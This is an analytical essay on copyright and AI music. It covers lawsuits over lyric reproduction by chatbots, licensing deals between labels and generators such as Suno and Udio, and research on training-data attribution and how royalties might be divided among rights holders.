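According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic argues that whoever prompts Claude for lyrics is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in dispute. The publishers had alleged that Anthropic was also liable for its users' infringement because it earned money from each request for lyrics, and the court allowed that claim to proceed, as Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) recounts. But Anthropic says the publishers dropped their claims of this kind the night before it filed its April brief. Their case over outputs now appears to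 depend on showing that Anthropic itself made the copies.

A German court has already accepted that argument against another developer. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT could reproduce. In TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz describes how GEMA obtained them. GEMA turned off web search so the answers had to come from the model. Using both ordinary ChatGPT and custom versions told to act as a "lyrics expert", it asked simple questions such as what the chorus was. One answer contained 25 consecutive words of a song and another just over 70. Some contained as few as 15, with errors.

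On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI liable. It reasoned that the operator, rather than a user who types a simple prompt, controls how the model composes its answer. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court accepted that control could pass to a user who "provoked" an output, but found that GEMA's prompts had not done so. OpenAI must stop reproducing the nine lyrics, disclose its revenue from them and pay damages. Each breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000.

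The court also rejected a comparison between language models and internet radio recorders, which older German cases had treated as neutral tools that people use to make private copies. The comparison would have put OpenAI in a position more like YouTube's, but the judges held that a language model determines the content itself. Guadamuz strongly disagrees with making OpenAI responsible for the outputs and expects the point to come up on appeal. His view has some support, because GEMA's team had told some versions of the chatbot to reproduce lyrics in full. But asking for a chorus is an ordinary request, and the model produces the words in the reply.

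OpenAI appealed the judgment in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), a Swiss law firm, and the appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report in the German music magazine laut.de. By then the same court had ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, an AI music generator, over six songs including "Mambo No. 5", but that judgment is not final either.

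If these rulings stand, an output filter will solve only part of a developer's problem. The Munich court held that a memorised lyric is a copy inside the model, even if no one asks for it. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) explains that in the Suno case the court compared a model to an MP3 file, which also stores music in altered form. A filter can block the copy from the output, but the copy stays in the model. In a case that the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, however, an English court found that the model stored no copies. Under that approach outputs matter more, which makes a good filter more important.

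The rulings also affect where a developer sets its threshold. A filter that catches 15 copied words even when they contain errors will also catch reviews, jokes and homework. YouTube can miss a copy, remove it when the owner complains and usually keep its safe harbour, but a developer under the Munich rule may already be liable when the answer appears. Developers have some reason to limit refusals, because users will drift away from a chatbot that refuses too much. But they still have a strong reason to prefer the top row of the table, with ten missed copies a day and 499,500 false flags, because rights holders can sue over missed copies, while most users who are wrongly refused will just close the chat.

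## Paying rights holders for training data

In June 2025 the three major record labels, Universal, Sony and Warner, were negotiating licences with Suno and Udio, two AI music generators they were also suing. One of their main demands was fingerprinting technology like Content ID to track when and how the generators used a particular song, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno upgrades AI Song Editor*. The labels also wanted a say in which products the two companies built. Bloomberg had earlier reported that the labels were asking for licence fees and a small stake in each company.

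The labels earn a lot from Content ID, so they had good reason to want a similar system for AI. Suno and Udio have since signed licences with several music companies, but they have said much more about who signed than about how money will reach the owner of a particular song.

### What the licences disclose

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and announced a subscription service, trained on licensed music, that would let users customise and share songs (Universal Music Group, 2025). Until the service launched, Udio would keep users' creations inside its platform and add fingerprinting and filtering. The announcement included no figures. The Decoder reported that Universal said it would pay artists for training on their songs and again when subscribers made new works from them.

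Warner signed with Udio that November. Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, and the music publisher Kobalt followed. The Kobalt deal will let users make remixes, covers and new songs from the voices and compositions of people who opt in, and those people will be credited and paid, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement*.

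Suno settled with Warner in November 2025 and later signed deals with BMG and Believe. On 9 September 2026 it replaced its old models with a licensed generation called v6. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) reports that Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said Suno would share part of its revenue with these partners from launch day and that the partners would decide how to distribute it. Brody would not disclose the financial terms to Axios (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026).

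Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). But 林 (2026) points out in *Suno推v6授權模型，AI做歌的收入怎麼分？* that the public announcements include no rates for individual artists, payment schedule or list of deductions.

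The opt-in also covers new songs made with AI, not training. Warner Music Group promises artists and songwriters a choice over the use of their names, likenesses, voices and compositions "in new AI songs". Brody said that Warner worked out which music to hand over for training, and Suno has not disclosed how many tracks it received or whether each artist agreed. A singer might therefore be able to stop fans from using her voice in AI songs, yet have had no say in whether the model was trained on her records.

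Suno has promised watermarks and fingerprints too, but these identify a track as Suno's after it leaves the platform. They help streaming services handle large amounts of AI music, but they can't show which recordings influenced a track. Klay, a start-up with licences from all three major labels, comes closer to what the labels asked for. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Klay emerges from relative obscurity to announce AI music deals*, Klay has developed a system that identifies the recordings that contribute to an output, though the company gave no details of how it built its model.

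### Why fingerprints aren't enough

Content ID can find a hit song in a wedding video because the recording is in the soundtrack. Identifying the song is nearly as simple in some AI products. If a subscriber picks a song and asks for a reggae version, that choice identifies the song to pay for. This covers the second of Universal's two promised payments with little new technology.

Payment for training is much harder to divide. Suppose someone asks a model for a sad country song about a dog. The model may have learned the sound of a pedal steel guitar from thousands of recordings and the usual way to resolve a chorus from millions. The song it generates may not match any of those recordings closely enough for a fingerprint to detect, even though many of them affected it slightly.

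Training data attribution tries to estimate those effects. Several start-ups, including Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse, already offer to track influence inside a model, according to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*. The most detailed public proposal for music is named after YouTube's Content ID.

### Generative Content ID

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, a working paper that they revised in late 2025, propose paying for each work according to what would have happened without it. Take a generated song and ask how likely the model was to produce it. Then remove one work from the training data, train the model again from the start, and ask how likely the new model is to produce the same song. The difference is the work's influence:

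influence = log P(output, model trained on everything) − log P(output, model trained on everything except this work)

If the first logarithm is −100 and the second is −106, the influence is 6. With natural logarithms, an influence of 6 means the model would be about 400 times less likely to produce that exact output if it had not been trained on the work. The influence is negative when removing a work makes the output more likely.

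Deng and colleagues prove that a work's influence on a passage equals the sum of its influences on the individual notes and other events in it. A platform could therefore calculate royalties for a ten-second extract without recomputing those influences.

The definition is clear but unaffordable, because a training set of 28,000 pieces would require 28,000 retrainings. The proposed system estimates the answer from the finished model instead:

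estimated influence = −g(output) × H⁻¹ × g(work)

A model consists of millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The gradient g(work) measures how the model's error on the training work changes as each parameter changes, and g(output) measures how the same changes affect the likelihood of the generated song. If changes that reduce the error on the work also make the output more likely, the work gets a positive score. The minus sign is there because training reduces error. H⁻¹, the inverse of a matrix called the Hessian, accounts for the rest of the training data. If thousands of other songs constrain a parameter, removing one song would barely change it.

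Even this requires too much computation when the model is large, so the researchers tested two methods, TRAK and LoGra, that compress the gradients first.

The researchers used two models that generate notes rather than audio. Music Transformer was trained on 5,000 excerpts of mostly classical music from a piano competition. Anticipatory Music Transformer, which has 124 million parameters, was fine-tuned on 28,000 excerpts from users' transcriptions of pop songs. To check their estimates, they removed random groups of excerpts, retrained the models and compared the actual changes in likelihood with the estimated ones.

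LoGra did better than TRAK. Its rank correlation with retraining was 0.354 for the piano model and 0.410 for the pop model, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relationship. Random scores had a correlation close to 0.

A correlation of 0.41 is better than chance, but I would not base a royalty statement on it. If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, the method ranks about 36 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of this error may come from the benchmark, since retraining is itself somewhat random. Errors may also cancel out when a platform adds up payments over millions of outputs, unless the method consistently undervalues certain kinds of music.

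### When similar music doesn't matter

Paying for the works that most resemble the output would take less compute. Deng and colleagues tried three similarity measures on the pop model. Two compared numerical summaries of the sound, and the third aligned the melodies. Their correlations with the retraining results were between 0.014 and 0.068, so they barely predicted influence in general.

Similarity was a better guide to influence among the few most influential training excerpts, which tended to resemble the outputs, as one would expect if the model had partly memorised them. But some excerpts that resembled the outputs had strongly negative influence. A listening study with 15 students showed a similar pattern, so the mismatch was not solely due to differences between the software's similarity scores and human judgements.

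The researchers also found "hidden influencers", excerpts that sounded unlike an output but had high influence scores. When they removed these excerpts and retrained, the model predicted a generated sample less well than when they removed excerpts at random. A composer's work could evidently teach a model something useful about harmony without leaving a recognisable tune in its output, and the composer would earn nothing under a rule that paid by similarity.

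These experiments are far from a commercial service. Suno generates audio, and the researchers have not shown in this work that the method is accurate for a large audio model. The pop model had also learned from other music before the researchers fine-tuned it, and the scores cover only the fine-tuning data. A royalty system that ignored the earlier training could leave out most of the people whose work the model used.

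The definition also handles duplicates poorly. If a training set contains two nearly identical recordings of the same song, removing either one changes little, because the model can learn the same thing from the other. Both may get scores near zero, even if removing them together would make a large difference. This could be a serious problem for popular music, where musicians quickly imitate distinctive ideas.

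### Dividing the money

Even perfectly accurate influence scores would not determine how much each owner should receive. Suppose an output draws on three works with scores of 6, 3 and 1. A platform could pay their owners in proportion to the scores, equally, or by rank, with the second owner receiving half as much as the first and the third receiving a third as much as the first.

Deng and colleagues simulated these rules for 500 outputs of the pop model. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone receives the same amount and approaches 1 if one recipient takes everything.

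| Rule | Shares for scores of 6, 3 and 1 | Gini, 10 works paid per output | Gini, 500 works paid per output | Royalties going to the top 1%, 500 works paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.864 | 0.262 | 2.6% |
| Proportional | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.876 | 0.311 | 3.2% |
| By rank | 55%, 27%, 18% | 0.914 | 0.563 | 10.8% |

Paying by rank is more equal than paying in proportion to scores in the three-work example, but much less equal in the simulation. When 500 works share the money, the rank rule gives about 15 per cent to the top-ranked work and 0.03 per cent to the last, however close their scores are. The simulated scores must have been fairly close, because paying in proportion to them was almost as equal as an even split.

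The number of works paid for each output matters more than the rule. If only the most influential work is paid, the Gini coefficient is 0.983 under all three rules. Even with accurate attribution, this setting would let a platform decide whether thousands of musicians receive something or a few receive nearly everything. Musicians therefore have reason to care about it at least as much as about the quality of the algorithm.

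The simulation also counts excerpts rather than owners. If one publisher owns several thousand of the 28,000 excerpts, the money will be more concentrated than the table shows.

### Simpler ways to pay

A platform could skip attribution and pay each owner according to its share of the training set. Water & Music lists LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide among the companies that do this. Owners can check their payments against a list of the training data, which is a big advantage over an attribution score that only the platform can calculate. But the payment doesn't depend on a track's quality, so owners earn more by supplying as many tracks as possible, and someone would soon supply thousands of AI-generated ones.

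The payments might also be small. Suno's annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million by February 2026, according to Axios. If Suno paid out a fifth of that and divided the money equally among a million recordings, each would earn $60 a year. Both the fifth and the million are assumptions. Attribution would shift money from some owners to others without increasing the total.

A levy would legally require AI companies to pay a percentage of their revenue to collecting societies. Many European countries already charge one on devices and blank media to compensate for private copying. A levy could provide money to songwriters who have no contract with any AI company, and companies would not have to negotiate with every owner. However, owners would normally lose the right to refuse, and the societies would need a rule for dividing the money. They might use streaming figures, which would favour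 musicians who are already popular.

Rights holders can also be paid a lump sum. LexisNexis reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle claims that it had pirated nearly half a million works. This arrangement is simple, and the money is meaningful for many authors, but it is a poor guide to what training data is worth. Judge William Alsup had already ruled that training on the books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not, so Anthropic was paying for how it had acquired the books. The amount per book did not depend on how much Claude had learned from it, and authors get no share of Claude's later revenue.

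In their talks with AI start-ups, the labels pushed for payment per play, closer to the streaming model, rather than lump sums, according to the Financial Times. This protects them if AI music becomes very popular but leaves them with less if it doesn't.

### Who would benefit

Musicians have worried from the start that labels won't pass the money on to them. After Universal's deal with Udio, Ron Gubitz of the Music Artists Coalition, an advocacy group, said that "participation without fair compensation isn't partnership; it's just permission", as Complete Music Update (2025) reported. The group also asked what happens when a song's co-writers or performers disagree about AI training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*.

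Labels already divide streaming income under contracts with their artists, and Content ID also pays the rights holder and leaves the artist's share to a contract. But an artist can compare a streaming statement with public play counts. To check her share of a Suno payment, she would need to know what the label received, which of her recordings it handed over and how it divided the money, and she can't currently find that out from anything the companies have published. Publishing the rule for dividing the money would help a great deal and would not require a breakthrough in attribution.

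Small rights holders may do better under training licenses than under Content ID, whose access rules exclude most of them. Merlin's deal with Udio covers independent labels, and participating artists who distribute through Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore can have their music included in v6. In November 2026 the AI company Sonilo signed a deal with the distributor Symphonic that promises artists compensation for training, though Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) notes that questions remain about royalties and consent.

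An attribution system could in principle score every work in the training set, including those of people who never applied, but it would still have to find out whom to pay. False ownership claims are already a problem for Content ID, though there the real musician can at least see a claim on her video and object. If someone else registers her song for training royalties, she may never notice, because nothing of hers disappears and she never knew about the money.

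EFF opposes a legal requirement to license training data, partly because the largest technology companies can afford licences and smaller competitors often can't. This concern seems right for large upfront fees. Suno recently raised more than $400 million, according to KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*, while a university group or a new start-up has no comparable budget for lawyers. A royalty set as a percentage of revenue is much easier on small developers, because a company with no revenue would owe nothing. Small developers would still have to negotiate with many owners, and the labels' reported request for equity suggests that they may not be satisfied with a percentage of revenue.

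Suno trained v6 without music from Universal or Sony, and Brody says the new models are its best yet. He credits research and users' preferences more than data. He has an interest in saying so while both labels are suing Suno, but if he is right, no single catalogue is indispensable. A label's influence on the model, measured by retraining without its music, could be much smaller than its share of the music people listen to.

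In the United States, rights holders may have no right to payment for training. Two days after Alsup's ruling in June 2025, another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case brought by authors, largely because they had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He suggested that authors with better evidence could often win. Music owners may have a stronger case than authors, since a generated song can compete directly with the songs the model was trained on.

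A finding that training is fair use would weaken the owners' position but wouldn't end the licences. Suno and Udio would still need permission to offer an artist's voice or let users remix a known recording, because the finding wouldn't cover those products. It also wouldn't necessarily excuse how a company obtained its copies. Suno has admitted that it took audio from YouTube with a downloading tool, and in August 2026 the labels added a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading.
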